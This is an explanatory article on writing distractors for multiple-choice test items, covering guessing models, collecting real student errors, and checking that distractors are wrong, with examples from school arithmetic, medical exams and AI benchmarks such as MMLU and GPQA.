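# Writing good distractors for multiple-choice tests, and why experts find it hard

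## What a distractor is for

Testing specialists call a multiple-choice question and its possible answers an item. The stem is the part that asks the question, the key is the answer that earns the mark, and the distractors are the wrong answers. The construct is the knowledge or skill the test is meant to measure. For example, an item for young schoolchildren might have the stem "What is 43 − 27?" and the options 16, 24, 26 and 70. The construct is two-digit subtraction, the key is 16, and the distractors are numbers that children reach when they mishandle the borrowing or add instead of subtracting.

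American schools adopted multiple-choice items more than a hundred years ago to save the time that essay questions take, according to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023). The advantages are much the same today. *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning* (Haladyna, 2022) lists good sampling of a whole course, reliable scores and quick marking. The US National Board of Medical Examiners' manual, *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021), recommends typically 100 or more items for a score that another test on the same material would reproduce. Marking that many essays per candidate would be impractical. AI developers like the format for the same reasons. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, can contain thousands of items across dozens of subjects, and a few lines of code can check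 each chosen letter against the key.

A multiple-choice question shows the correct answer on the page. A child who has to write down the result of 43 − 27 must produce 16 unaided, but a child who is given options only has to prefer 16 to the alternatives. If the alternatives look silly, a child who cannot subtract will choose 16 too. Distractors are meant to prevent this.

### Correct answers and best answers

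In the subtraction item, 16 is right and every other number is wrong, but many items involve degrees of correctness. The Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, a digest of rules that Haladyna and Steven Downing compiled in 1989, allows both "correct answer" and "best answer" formats, and in a best-answer item the distractors may have some merit.

Billings and colleagues illustrate this with a 32-year-old man who has grown steadily weaker over four days, had a respiratory infection ten days ago, and has no tendon reflexes. Test-takers must choose the most likely diagnosis. Experts would agree on Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, but they would also grant that the four distractors, among them polio and the muscle-weakening disease myasthenia gravis, are somewhat likely. The distractors are wrong because they are less likely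 than Guillain-Barré. Myasthenia gravis, for example, can also weaken the face and limbs, but it usually leaves the reflexes intact, and this patient has none.

A comparison of that kind needs a single scale, and writers often fail to supply one. Billings and colleagues give the example of an item that asks which statement is true of pseudogout, a joint disease, and offers one option each on heredity, pain, how often women get it, and treatment. The test-taker has to decide whether a claim about how common the disease is among women is truer than a claim about how rarely it causes sharp joint pain. Medical knowledge cannot settle that, and an expert could not explain why the distractors are wrong, because the item gives no scale for comparing the options.

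### Plausible to one person, wrong to another

A distractor must be plausible to someone who lacks the knowledge being tested and wrong, for a reason one can state, to someone who has it. The *Question-Writing Guidelines* (2025) that the American College of Veterinary Internal Medicine (ACVIM) gives its exam writers state that a candidate with the required knowledge will be able to answer, a candidate without it will not, and incorrect answers "should look correct to the less knowledgeable".

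A distractor should tempt students who lack the skill being tested and be clearly wrong to those who have it. One option can do both because these demands concern different people. For example, 26 is a good distractor for 43 − 27. It looks plausible to a child who is shaky on borrowing, because it has two digits, is smaller than 43, and ends in the correct digit. A child who can subtract can show that it is wrong by adding 27 to 26, which gives 53. An answer of 900 can also be shown to be wrong, but it tempts nobody, so it adds nothing to the question. An option that even experts find tempting because it is defensible is a second correct answer, and students who deserve marks lose them by choosing it.

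Good distractors have almost no effect on test-takers who know the material. Billings and colleagues turn this into a check for writers called the "cover-the-options" rule. Someone who knows the material should usually be able to name the key after reading the stem with the options covered. Distractors matter for everyone else, because their quality affects how often people who can't answer the question get the mark anyway.

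### Where plausibility ends and trickery begins

Item-writing manuals advise making distractors attractive but avoiding trick questions, and the line between the two is less obvious than the manuals imply. The Schreyer Institute's digest describes trick items as ones that "mislead or deceive examinees into answering incorrectly". Read literally, that covers every distractor that works, since an attractive wrong answer leads some people to answer incorrectly. The definition should specify that a trick item misleads examinees who have the knowledge being tested, whereas a plausible distractor misleads those who lack it.

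Two of Haladyna's examples show the difference between a strong distractor and a trick. He calls it a trick to ask which country Panama hats come from, with Panama among the options. (He gives the answer as Chile, but the hats come from Ecuador.) Panama tempts only people who don't know where the hats come from, so if the item is meant to test knowledge of where things are made, Panama is a strong distractor. A better complaint is that few courses have any reason to teach the fact. The other example asks which river is the longest "in Turkey", with the Kızılırmak as key and the Euphrates and Tigris as distractors. Haladyna remarks that this too may count as a trick, because those two rivers are very long but shared with other countries. This one is a trick, because the Euphrates is longer and does flow in Turkey, so a student who knows geography well can lose the mark by reading "in" differently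 from the item writer.

The subtraction item would become a trick if the stem read "What is 43 − 27, to the nearest ten?" with the last four words in small type and 16 still among the options. Children who subtracted correctly but missed the small type would choose 16 and lose the mark.

The writer's intention is a poor guide to which items are tricks. Roberts (1993), in *An Empirical-Study on the Nature of Trick Test Questions*, asked students what makes a question a trick, and they gave the highest ratings to the writer's intention and the presence of several correct answers. He then had students sort a set of statistics items, some of which he had classified in advance as tricks. They did only slightly better than chance, and they sorted the intentional tricks about as well as the accidental ones. He concluded that trickiness is a less clear concept than textbook authors suggest. A writer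 can therefore write a trick question without meaning to, and the practical question is whether people who know the material get the item wrong.

### Three words for how an item behaves

Responses from real test-takers can be used to measure an item's difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the share of test-takers who answer the item correctly, so a higher value means an easier item, and a difficulty of 0.90 means that nine in ten got it right. Discrimination is how much better strong test-takers do on the item than weak ones, where strength usually means the score on the whole test. An item that both groups answer equally well has a discrimination of zero and doesn't help tell them apart. A trick can make discrimination negative if it catches enough strong test-takers.

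A functional distractor is one that enough test-takers choose and that draws weaker ones more than stronger ones. *Functional Distractors* (Haladyna and Downing, 1988) describes it as a plausible wrong answer that discriminates negatively, meaning that weaker test-takers choose it more often. The usual threshold for "enough" is 5%, which is a convention. *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions* (Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed, 2009), for instance, counts a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 5% of students chose it or if it appealed more to the top students than to the bottom ones. Whether a distractor reaches 5% depends as much on the group as on the option. A wrong answer to a simple arithmetic question may well be functional among eight-year-olds but won't be among accountants.

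### What a dead distractor costs

A simple model puts a price on distractors that nobody takes seriously. Suppose a test-taker knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, choosing each time among the *m* options that look possible, the key included. The expected score is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

The first term represents knowledge and the second luck. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for five-option items, with *m* fixed at 5. For writing distractors, it is more useful to let *m* be the number of live options than the number of printed ones.

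Suppose a student knows 60 of the answers on a 100-item test with four options per item, so that *k* = 0.6. If all four options seem plausible, the student guesses on the other 40 items, gets a quarter of them right on average, and scores 60 + 10 = 70. If two distractors in every item are so weak that the student rules them out immediately, half the guesses succeed and the score rises to 60 + 20 = 80, although the student knows no more than before. Such items are easy to write. Haladyna shows one that asks for the most important factor in growing avocados and offers "good luck" and "a green thumb" beside two sensible answers, and he notes that it has essentially two plausible options.

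The bonus is not the same for everyone:

| Share of answers known | Expected score, four live options | Expected score, two live options | Points added by the dead distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| 0.3 | 47.5% | 65% | 17.5 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 95% | 2.5 |

Implausible distractors make guessing easier, which helps students who know less the most and so narrows the gap between weak and strong students. Students who know 30% and 90% of the material score an average of 45 points apart when four options are plausible, but only 30 points apart when two are. Students can also pass while knowing less. Pink and colleagues calculate that on a five-option test, a pass mark of 60% corresponds to knowing half the answers. If only two of the five options are plausible, a student who knows 20% reaches the same mark.

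Correcting the scores afterwards doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) sets out the traditional correction, which divides the number of wrong answers by one less than the number of options and subtracts the result from the number of right answers. With four live options, it works for the student above, who has 70 right and 30 wrong: 70 − 30/3 = 60. With two live options, the student has 80 right and 20 wrong, and the correction gives 80 − 20/3, or about 73, because the formula uses the number of options on the page rather than the number the student considered.

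Haladyna thinks that testers worry too much about guessing, since a test-taker would have to be extremely lucky to score much higher than they deserve. He is right about luck, which evens out over a long test, but the ten points in the example are an average, and a longer test with equally weak distractors would not reduce them. How much they matter depends on how the score is used. If a teacher only wants to rank a class, and everyone gains according to the same formula, the expected order stays the same, although the gaps between scores narrow and chance can more easily change the actual order. When the number itself matters, as with a pass mark or the percentage that an AI developer reports for a model on a benchmark, the inflation directly distorts the conclusion.

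The model is crude because it ignores partial knowledge. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible", and Pink and colleagues say they deliberately leave out informed guessing to keep their baseline simple. Most test-takers know something, as Kanzow and colleagues assume. A child who knows that taking a number away from 43 must leave less than 43 will rule out 70 and hesitate over the rest, so *m* is 3 for that child and 4 for a classmate who has no idea. The spread of wrong answers alone doesn't show whether people guessed at random. Random guessing would produce an even spread across the distractors, but *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) notes that several good distractors, each catching people with a different piece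 of partial knowledge, would produce one too.

Partial knowledge usually raises scores above the model's prediction, while misinformation, which Frary treats as a separate case, lowers them below it. A child who consistently uses a faulty method of borrowing will work out an answer to 43 − 27, find it among the options and mark it with confidence. The child scores nothing, where blind guessing would have earned a quarter of a mark on average. If the student with *k* = 0.6 holds false beliefs like this on 10 of the 40 remaining items and guesses among four options on the other 30, the expected score falls from 70 to 67.5, but only if the options include the wrong answers the student believes.

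## Finding wrong answers that people really give

If a child works out 24 for 43 − 27 and 24 is not among the options, the child knows something has gone wrong and can try again or guess. A writer therefore needs to know which wrong answers people reach, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them the question without any options.

### Asking before writing

The procedure has five steps:

1. Put the stem, as an open question, to people like those who will take the test.
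2. Collect their wrong answers.
3. Group the answers by the error behind them.
4. Keep the errors that occur often.
5. Record why each remaining answer is wrong.

Colleagues know too much to be used in the first step. For a benchmark, this step means putting the open question to AI models, whose mistakes may not resemble a student's. One school class is a small sample. If 5% of children make a particular error, there is about a one in five chance that nobody in a class of 30 makes it (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). With 100 children, that chance falls below 1%.

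Suppose that 100 eight-year-olds answer "What is 43 − 27?" on paper. Sixty-two write 16, 14 write 24, nine write 26 and five write 70. The other ten write ten different numbers. A child gets 24 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, so that the ones column becomes 7 − 3. A child gets 26 by borrowing ten to make 13 − 7 in the ones column, then forgetting to reduce the tens digit from 4 to 3. Adding the two numbers gives 70. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list all three among the errors they observed in schoolchildren's subtraction. The ten single answers are probably slips, such as miscounting 13 − 7, and the writer can drop them. The note on 24 might read "took 3 from 7 in the ones column; wrong because 24 + 27 is 51".

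The numbers in the stem need as much care as the options, because an error doesn't always lead to a wrong answer:

| What the child does | 43 − 27 | 47 − 23 | 42 − 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts correctly | 16 | 24 | 15 |
| Takes the smaller digit from the larger | 24 | 24 | 25 |
| Borrows without reducing the tens | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| Adds | 70 | 70 | 69 |

No column in 47 − 23 needs borrowing, so a child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger gets the right answer, 24. The child would get credit for a skill they lack, and the writer couldn't use the error as a distractor. The stem 42 − 27 does need borrowing, but a child who makes the same error gets 25, and so does a child who borrows and forgets to reduce the tens digit, which leaves the writer one distractor short. This happens whenever the top ones digit is five less than the bottom one, because swapping the digits gives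 5 and borrowing gives 10 − 5, which is also 5. In 43 − 27 the ones digits differ by four, so the two errors give different answers, 24 and 26. Writers can catch these problems by working every known error through a stem before settling on the numbers.

Grouping wrong answers can take more work than counting identical ones. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic was random. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. For a word problem that required 2,975 + 1,828, he gave 3,191 instead of 4,803. The teacher saw only the answer and assumed he had trouble with word problems as well. But 3,191 follows from his rule. He worked out 5 + 8 = 13 and wrote 1, then 7 + 2 = 9, then 9 + 8 = 17 and wrote 1 again,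 then 2 + 1 = 3.

Different errors can also produce the same answer. Some children raise the tens digit by one when they borrow, and others lower the bottom tens digit instead of the top one. Both errors give 36 for 43 − 27. Brown and VanLehn don't attribute an error to a child until it accounts for that child's answers to a whole test. A writer who only needs a distractor can be less strict, because a child who writes 36 can't subtract reliably, whichever error caused it. A teacher who wants the chosen option to show what to reteach needs more items, on which the two errors give different answers.

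### Why the same errors keep turning up

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, called systematic errors "bugs", borrowing the programmers' word, and used a computer system to diagnose 1,300 pupils from a collection of 20,000 test items. Knowing a child's bug makes it possible to predict which new problems the child will get wrong and which digits the child will write. By 1980 the group had analysed several thousand pupils' tests and was finding few new bugs. A narrow skill therefore seems to have a limited number of common errors, and a writer who has collected them once can use them as distractors in many items.

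Brown and VanLehn also have a theory of where bugs come from. A child who has learned only part of a procedure, or forgotten part of it, follows it until some step looks impossible. For a child who never mastered borrowing, that step is 3 − 7. The child then often improvises, for example by swapping the digits, which gives 24, or by writing 0 in the column, which gives 20. Some children just stop there. Brown and VanLehn had seen children do all three. Their theory also predicts that some will copy down the top digit, which gives 23, but they had never seen anyone do it. Copying the 3 seems no odder than writing a 0, so a writer relying on imagination could easily have chosen 23 rather than 20 as a distractor.

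Bugs don't explain every wrong answer. Young and O'Shea (1981), in *Errors in Children's Subtraction*, tested a model of faulty strategies on more than 1,500 subtraction problems done by ten-year-olds. It accounted for about two-thirds of the errors, leaving aside those in which a child misremembered a number fact. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, were less impressed with this line of work and pointed out that diagnostic programs had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. The first figure is a share of errors, while the second is a share of children. A child who switches between faulty methods might go undiagnosed even though each error is familiar. The share of errors matters more for writing distractors, because an error only has to be common in the group to be useful.

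### Misconceptions in science

Physics and statistics students also make predictable mistakes, but more often because of a false belief than a faulty procedure. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test whose distractors express such beliefs. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes and colleagues published in 1992. It tests Newtonian mechanics with everyday situations, and its distractors are common-sense ideas about motion, such as that a moving object must have a force pushing it along. It grew out of an earlier test by Ibrahim Halloun and Hestenes, who first had students write out their answers and then turned the most common misconceptions into options. They also interviewed students about their reasoning. Interviews help with the third step of the procedure because students can explain answers that the writer would otherwise have to interpret.

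A statistics test of the same type shows how strongly a misconception can attract people. In *Examining Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions for Classroom Assessments*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2018) gave it to 125 graduate students in the life sciences, most of whom had already taken a statistics course. One item concerns a lake where adult bass average 12.3 inches, with a standard deviation of 3 inches. A random sample of 100 fish averages 11.2 inches, and the question is whether the fish are smaller than usual. One distractor is that nobody can say, because the difference of 1.1 inches is less than one standard deviation. That confuses the variation among single fish with the variation among averages of 100 fish. The standard deviation of those averages is only 3/√100 = 0.3 inches, so the sample average is more than three and a half standard deviations below normal.

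The distractor drew 54% of the students and the key only 23%. Students with higher scores on the whole test chose the key more often, and weaker students chose the distractors more often, as a test writer would want. Liu and colleagues included "I don't know" as an option, but only 10% of students chose it, and almost none of the weakest did. Many of those who got the item wrong apparently thought they knew the answer.

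### Sorting written answers

Written answers are harder to sort than numerical ones, because students with the same misconception rarely write the same sentence, and somebody has to read them all. Shin, Guo and Gierl (2019), in *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches*, used a computer for part of this work. They took 1,515 zero-scoring answers by tenth-graders to a biology question about three processes that cells use to control what passes through the cell membrane. After correcting the spelling, they ran a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. They considered up to 50 groups and chose 22, mainly because that number fitted the data best. The program then produced keywords and a short summary for each group, which subject experts could use to judge the errors and write distractors. One group of students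 had described the movement of the flagellum, the tail that some cells use to swim, and that became an option.

Shin and colleagues call all 22 groups misconceptions, but the label doesn't fit all of them. In one group the keywords include mRNA, tRNA, translation and transcription. Its summary begins with a true statement, that mRNA carries messages from the nucleus, and goes on to a false one, that tRNA transports DNA. These students had remembered something about cells that had nothing to do with the membrane. Answers like this can still make good distractors, but they are wrong for a different reason, and the writer has to record that reason. Using only answers with a score of zero also leaves out students who named one process correctly and got the others wrong, and their errors may be different. Shin and colleagues did not try the new distractors on test-takers.

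For short typed answers, test writers can find distractors almost entirely by counting how often people give each wrong answer. Braam, van der Velde and van Rijn (2025), in *Generating Competitive Distractors from Student Error Data*, started with more than 12 million answers that pupils in Dutch secondary schools had typed while practising German vocabulary. Their script kept the wrong answers whose spelling was close to the right one. It removed those with three-letter sequences that don't exist in German, because these are more likely to be typing slips than false beliefs about spelling. It then ranked the remaining answers, more than 117,000, by frequency. Braam and colleagues needed 4,118 distractors, two for each of 2,059 vocabulary items. All but 2.38% came from the pupils' answers, and a rule that generates misspellings supplied the rest.

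The filters suit a spelling test, but in a test of meaning the first one would discard the most useful errors, such as giving the word for "spoon" when the answer is the word for "fork". Braam and colleagues also warn that the errors may not carry over to other groups of learners. A French speaker, who knows the word *ligue*, will probably make different errors with the English word "league" than a German speaker. Like Shin and colleagues, Braam and colleagues have yet to find out how often learners choose the distractors.

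### Building distractors from the parts of a problem

A writer who has no students to ask can start with two questions that Shin and colleagues take from earlier advice to item writers: What is a common error in solving this problem? What do students usually confuse this idea with?

Guttman and Schlesinger proposed a more systematic method in 1967, in *Systematic Construction of Distractors for Ability and Achievement Test Items*. The test writer lists the features, or facets, that an answer has to get right and constructs distractors by getting one or more of them wrong. For example, an item might ask for the area of a right-angled triangle with sides of 6, 8 and 10 centimetres. The student has to pick the two sides that meet at the right angle and halve their product, which gives 24 square centimetres. Forgetting to halve gives 48, picking the sides of 6 and 10 gives 30, and making both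 mistakes gives 60.

Each distractor made this way is based on a specific error, so a teacher can see from students' choices which facet is causing trouble. But the method generates errors that students could make, and some may be as rare as copying down the top digit in 43 − 27. If hardly anyone makes both mistakes about the triangle at once, few students will choose 60. Trying the open question on even a few dozen students would help the writer check this.

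### Subjects without faulty procedures

In history, medicine and vocabulary, people mostly go wrong by confusing things that resemble each other or belong together, so a writer can look for distractors among those things. A wrong name given in answer to a question about the Second World War, for example, doesn't come from a rule of calculation.

Test writers usually start with the category of the key. If the stem is "Who was the British prime minister when the Second World War began?", the key is Neville Chamberlain and the other options should be prime ministers too. Winston Churchill is the strongest distractor, because he led Britain for most of the war but took office only in May 1940. Stanley Baldwin came just before Chamberlain, and Clement Attlee took over in 1945. Field Marshal Montgomery would be a weaker choice, since a student who knows only that he was a soldier can rule him out.

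Another good source is statements that are true but don't answer the question. Asked which event led Britain to declare war on Germany in September 1939, a student with a vague memory of the period may choose the German annexation of Austria because they recognise that it happened. Germany did annex Austria, in March 1938, but Britain went to war over the invasion of Poland. Medicine has many items like this. If the stem asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, the key is vitamin C, and the writer can add vitamin D, which prevents rickets, vitamin B1, which prevents beriberi, and vitamin B3, which prevents pellagra. Each distractor is the right answer to a related question, so the writer already knows why it is wrong here.

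Choosing distractors for their similar meaning is riskier. Ludewig, Schwerter and McElvany (2023), in *The Features of Plausible but Incorrect Options*, studied this with a German test in which children pick the best synonym for a word from five options. They analysed 924 fourth-graders' answers to 25 items. For each option, they measured how common the word is in children's books, how similar its spelling is to that of the stem word, and how similar the contexts are in which the two words occur. They also had 21 adults rate how close the two words are in meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (strict synonyms).

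They then fitted a model that gives the probability that a child with vocabulary knowledge θ chooses option *k*:

*P*(*k*) = exp(*a*ₖθ + *c*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼθ + *c*ⱼ)

The sum is over all the item's options. The constant *c*ₖ reflects how attractive an option is in general, and *a*ₖ reflects how its attractiveness changes as knowledge increases. The key should have the largest *a*, so that the best-informed children choose it. A good distractor has a smaller *a* but a *c* large enough to attract children who know less.

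Distractors that occur in similar contexts to the stem word were more attractive, and they made items harder and better at separating strong children from weak ones. Distractors with similar spelling attracted mainly the weakest children. Near-synonyms made items worse because able children chose them too. Ludewig and colleagues give the example of "king" with the options "monarch" and "crown". "Monarch" is the better synonym, but an able child might choose "crown" because people say "property of the crown" when they mean the king's. In seven of the 25 items, even the ablest children did not clearly prefer any single option. The model predicts that a distractor splits the best children between itself and the key once its rating comes within 0.3 to 0.5 points of the key's, depending on how common the words are. For "king", "palace" is a safer distractor than "crown" because it occurs in similar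 contexts but clearly means something else.

The evidence on relatedness and spelling is weaker than the evidence on synonymy. Synonymy explained most of the differences between options, and the other features each added between one and five percentage points to the share of variance explained. Ludewig and colleagues studied only 25 items and did not rewrite any of them to see what changed. Related distractors had much more effect when the stem word was common, which fits the lesson of 47 − 23. A child who has never met the stem word probably can't tell that any option is related to it and has to guess, so a stem can be too hard for its distractors to work, as well as too easy.

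### Real errors against arbitrary ones

Shin and colleagues prefer errors taken from students to errors that writers imagine, because students' answers show how people actually go wrong. This advice is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that it produces better items. The nearest comparison, Riegel's *Distractor Method Study* (1950), is old and not very encouraging. It used twelve experimental sections of the SAT, the American college admission test, each with 20 mathematics items. Some items had distractors that result from wrong methods, some had arbitrary ones, and some had a mixture. The items with arbitrary distractors were easier but just as reliable, and neither the average score nor the spread of scores on a section changed significantly. Riegel concluded that arbitrary distractors were good enough for mathematics aptitude items.

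This is hard to reconcile with the vocabulary results, since distractors that improve discrimination would normally make a test more reliable too. The studies differ in subject, age group and method, so it is hard to say why their results differ. Riegel's comparison is also not quite the one a test writer needs, which is between errors collected from students and plausible errors made up by a writer.

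Unsurprisingly, arbitrary distractors made the items easier. A child who works out 24 for 43 − 27 and sees the options 16, 19, 31 and 58 can tell that 24 is wrong because it isn't listed. Riegel's result suggests that collecting errors may not be worth the trouble if a test only has to rank applicants. It is more useful when the score itself matters, as with a pass mark, or when a teacher will use the answers, since a teacher can act on a child's choice of 24 but learns nothing from a choice of 31.

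## Making sure every distractor is wrong

After collecting tempting errors, a writer still has to prove, as a separate step, that each one is wrong. The closer a distractor is to the correct answer, the more people it tempts and the harder it is to disprove. For example, "crown" tempts children looking for a synonym for "king" because it nearly is one.

If an expert could defend a distractor, the item has a second correct answer, and people who know the subject lose marks for choosing it. On a sound four-option item, everyone who knows the answer gets the mark and so do a quarter of the blind guessers, a gap of 75 percentage points. If there is a second correct answer and the people who know the subject split evenly between the two, only half of them get the mark, and the gap shrinks to 25 points. If more than three-quarters of them choose the one that the writer counts as wrong, they do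 worse than the guessers.

A perfect key is no protection. ACVIM tells its writers that correct answers must be "absolutely correct", and an item can meet that standard while one of its distractors is absolutely correct too. Four checks help, and the cheap ones come first:

1. Write down why each distractor is wrong.
2. Narrow the stem until it excludes every distractor.
3. Have a second expert answer without seeing the key.
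4. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.

### A reason for each distractor

For each distractor, the writer should be able to complete the sentence "This is wrong because …" with a fact that another expert would accept. If the distractor is 24 for 43 − 27, "because the answer is 16" isn't enough, since the writer could say that just as confidently if 24 were also right.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an item that would have failed this check, from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the widely used benchmark MMLU. The stem asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles, and the key is "zero". This happens, for instance, when a nucleus emits one alpha particle, which lowers the number by two, and two beta particles, which raise it by one each. One of the distractors, written by a language model, is "does not change".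 Anyone who does the sum correctly finds two options with the same meaning, and the tested models' answers were split between them. A quick glance might miss the problem because one option is a number and the other a phrase, but trying to finish the sentence "'Does not change' is wrong because …" would reveal it.

Items from older, human sources can have the same fault. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, found a logic question in MMLU whose answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect. Both mean "F and L and not C".

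Balepur and colleagues used language models as judges to look for such items in samples from both benchmarks. The judges found distractors that were actually correct in 10% of the MMLU items and 22% of the MMLU-Pro items. Ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, and part of this drop is spurious because models lose marks for choosing correct answers. A rough calculation suggests that this explains less than half of the drop. If a model that knows the answer chooses the correct option that is marked wrong half the time, the extra 12% of items with this flaw cost it about 6 of the 16 points.

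The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the judges seem to flag too much. When human experts checked MMLU for Gema and colleagues, they found more than one correct answer in only about 1.5% of its questions. The rise from 10% to 22% is easier to trust than either figure alone, since the same judge rated both tests.

The rise could come from having more distractors, even if each one is as good as before. MMLU has four options per item and MMLU-Pro has up to ten. If three distractors have a 90% chance of all being wrong, nine equally good ones have a chance of only 0.9³, or about 73%, so about 27% of items would have a second correct answer.

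### A stem that leaves one answer

A stem that is too broad can make a distractor correct. The earlier item about Neville Chamberlain asks who was British prime minister when the Second World War began. If it asked who was prime minister during the war, Churchill would also be right, and so would Attlee, who took office in July 1945, before Japan surrendered.

Stems that contain "not" or "except" need special care, because almost any irrelevant option satisfies them. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced the distractors in four benchmarks with city names, expecting the key to become obvious, and then examined 30 items that language models still got wrong. In 15 of them the stem was negative, so the cities were correct answers too. For example, Paris is a correct answer to "Which of these is not a mammal?" In six other items, a city happened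 to be a plausible answer to the question.

The MMLU re-annotation by Gema and colleagues, called MMLU-Redux, shows how much damage a missing detail in the stem can do. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects. They asked first whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and then whether that option was the key. Where they could, they looked up the original source. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error:

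| Problem | Estimated share of MMLU questions |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| More than one correct answer | 1.54% |
| Wrong key | 1.42% |
| No correct answer | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

The errors cluster in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors, and 33 of those had the wrong answer marked as correct, probably because something went wrong when the benchmark's makers extracted questions from a textbook. Scoring the models only on the virology questions without errors moved Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 16th place to joint first.

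Second correct answers cluster in professional law, where the experts found them in 11 of 100 questions. Law is also the largest subject, with 1,534 questions, so it accounts for nearly four-fifths of the estimated total in the benchmark. The law questions are based on US law but don't state this or make clear which jurisdiction applies. Rules differ between jurisdictions, so a distractor that is wrong in one may be right in another. Naming the jurisdiction in the stem would probably repair many of these items. Gema and colleagues call missing context especially hard to catch. A checker who shares the writer's assumptions may well fill in the missing context without noticing.

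A distractor that makes two claims is also hard to rule out, because one of them may be true. If an option says "do Y because of Z", and Y is the right treatment but Z is the wrong reason, an expert has to guess which half counts. The Medical College of Wisconsin advises item writers to cut such options down to a single point.

### Best-answer items need a criterion

In a best-answer item, the written reason for rejecting a distractor has to show that it is worse than the key, and the stem has to give the criterion for comparing them.

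Writers don't always notice that they have written a best-answer item. One test is to delete the key and ask whether an expert would now accept one of the other options. This problem came up in *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025), which made benchmarks harder by replacing a random option with "none of the above". When the replaced option is the key, "none of the above" is the right answer only if every distractor is wrong. One of the paper's examples asks which definition best describes media convergence. The key is the merging of different forms of media into a unified digital format, and the paper names the merger of media outlets into large corporations as the second-best answer. Another option, information delivered in different formats through various digital channels, seems at least as close. A classifier trained for the paper labelled about 20% of MMLU items as best-answer.

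NCCPA's *Checklist For Writing Multiple-Choice Questions* (2022), written for the exams that certify physician assistants in the US, recommends putting "most" or "best" in the question, along with "of the following". That phrase matters because the best answer may not be on the list. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a surgical resident reviewed 55 two-option questions about surgery. The resident always preferred the key to the distractor, but for two questions thought an unlisted option would have been better than either.

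A question that asks for the "best" option can have more than one defensible answer if it doesn't state a criterion. For example, if a question asks for the best treatment for uncomplicated appendicitis, one surgeon may choose an operation because the disease can't come back, and another may choose antibiotics because they avoid an operation. "Which of the following treatments carries the lowest risk of recurrence?" has one answer, and the writer can explain why each distractor is wrong.

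Ranking the options is a good way to test the criterion. For the patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, NBME (2003) put the five diagnoses on a line from least to most correct. Polio is the least correct, followed by myasthenia gravis. Polymyositis, an inflammation of the muscles, is right next to the key, so it is the distractor that most needs a written reason why it is wrong. One such reason is that it usually takes weeks or months to develop. If a second expert ranks a different option as most correct, the criterion or the facts in the stem need work.

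### A second expert who hasn't seen the key

The writer knows which option is supposed to be right, which makes the others look wrong. A second expert should therefore answer the item without seeing the answer key, then name any other option they could defend.

A review of medical exam questions by Recchia and colleagues suggests that seeing a proposed answer can sway a checker. The doctors saw an AI model's answer and reasoning, but not the answer key. Before the last 170 of the 319 questions, Recchia and colleagues told them that the model did badly on this set of questions. One doctor, who answered all the questions, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other doctors, who divided the same questions among themselves, showed no such change, and the questions before and after the warning were different.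 The evidence is therefore mixed, but hiding the key from checkers takes no extra work.

The best-known use of expert checking in AI evaluation is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it. The writer then revised the question, and a third expert tried to answer it. One of GPQA's creators reports in a post on an NYU site that these validators chose the key 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, they later described their own mistake, which raises agreement to 74%. The other 26% includes both faulty questions and mistakes that validators didn't report, so at most 26% of the questions are faulty, unless validators sometimes chose the key for a bad reason.

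Expert checking is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000, and its creator roughly estimated 30 minutes to write each question and 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks. By that estimate, checking takes as long as writing.

A validator choosing the keyed answer also doesn't prove that every distractor is wrong. Suppose an item has two equally defensible options and experts choose between them at random. On average, half of such items would pass a check by one validator, and a quarter would pass a check by two. Asking validators which other options they could defend would catch many of these.

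### Settling disagreements

A writer who decides what to do after reading an objection will be tempted to explain it away, so the rule should come first. A sensible one has three parts:

- If the validator finds a slip in their own reasoning, keep the item.
- If the validator defends another option and the writer can't refute the defence, change the stem or the distractor and send the item to an expert who hasn't seen it.
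- If the next expert objects too, drop the item.

Settling the answer by a vote among experts is worse, because if two out of three choose the key, the third may still be right, and test-takers who reason like the third will lose the mark.

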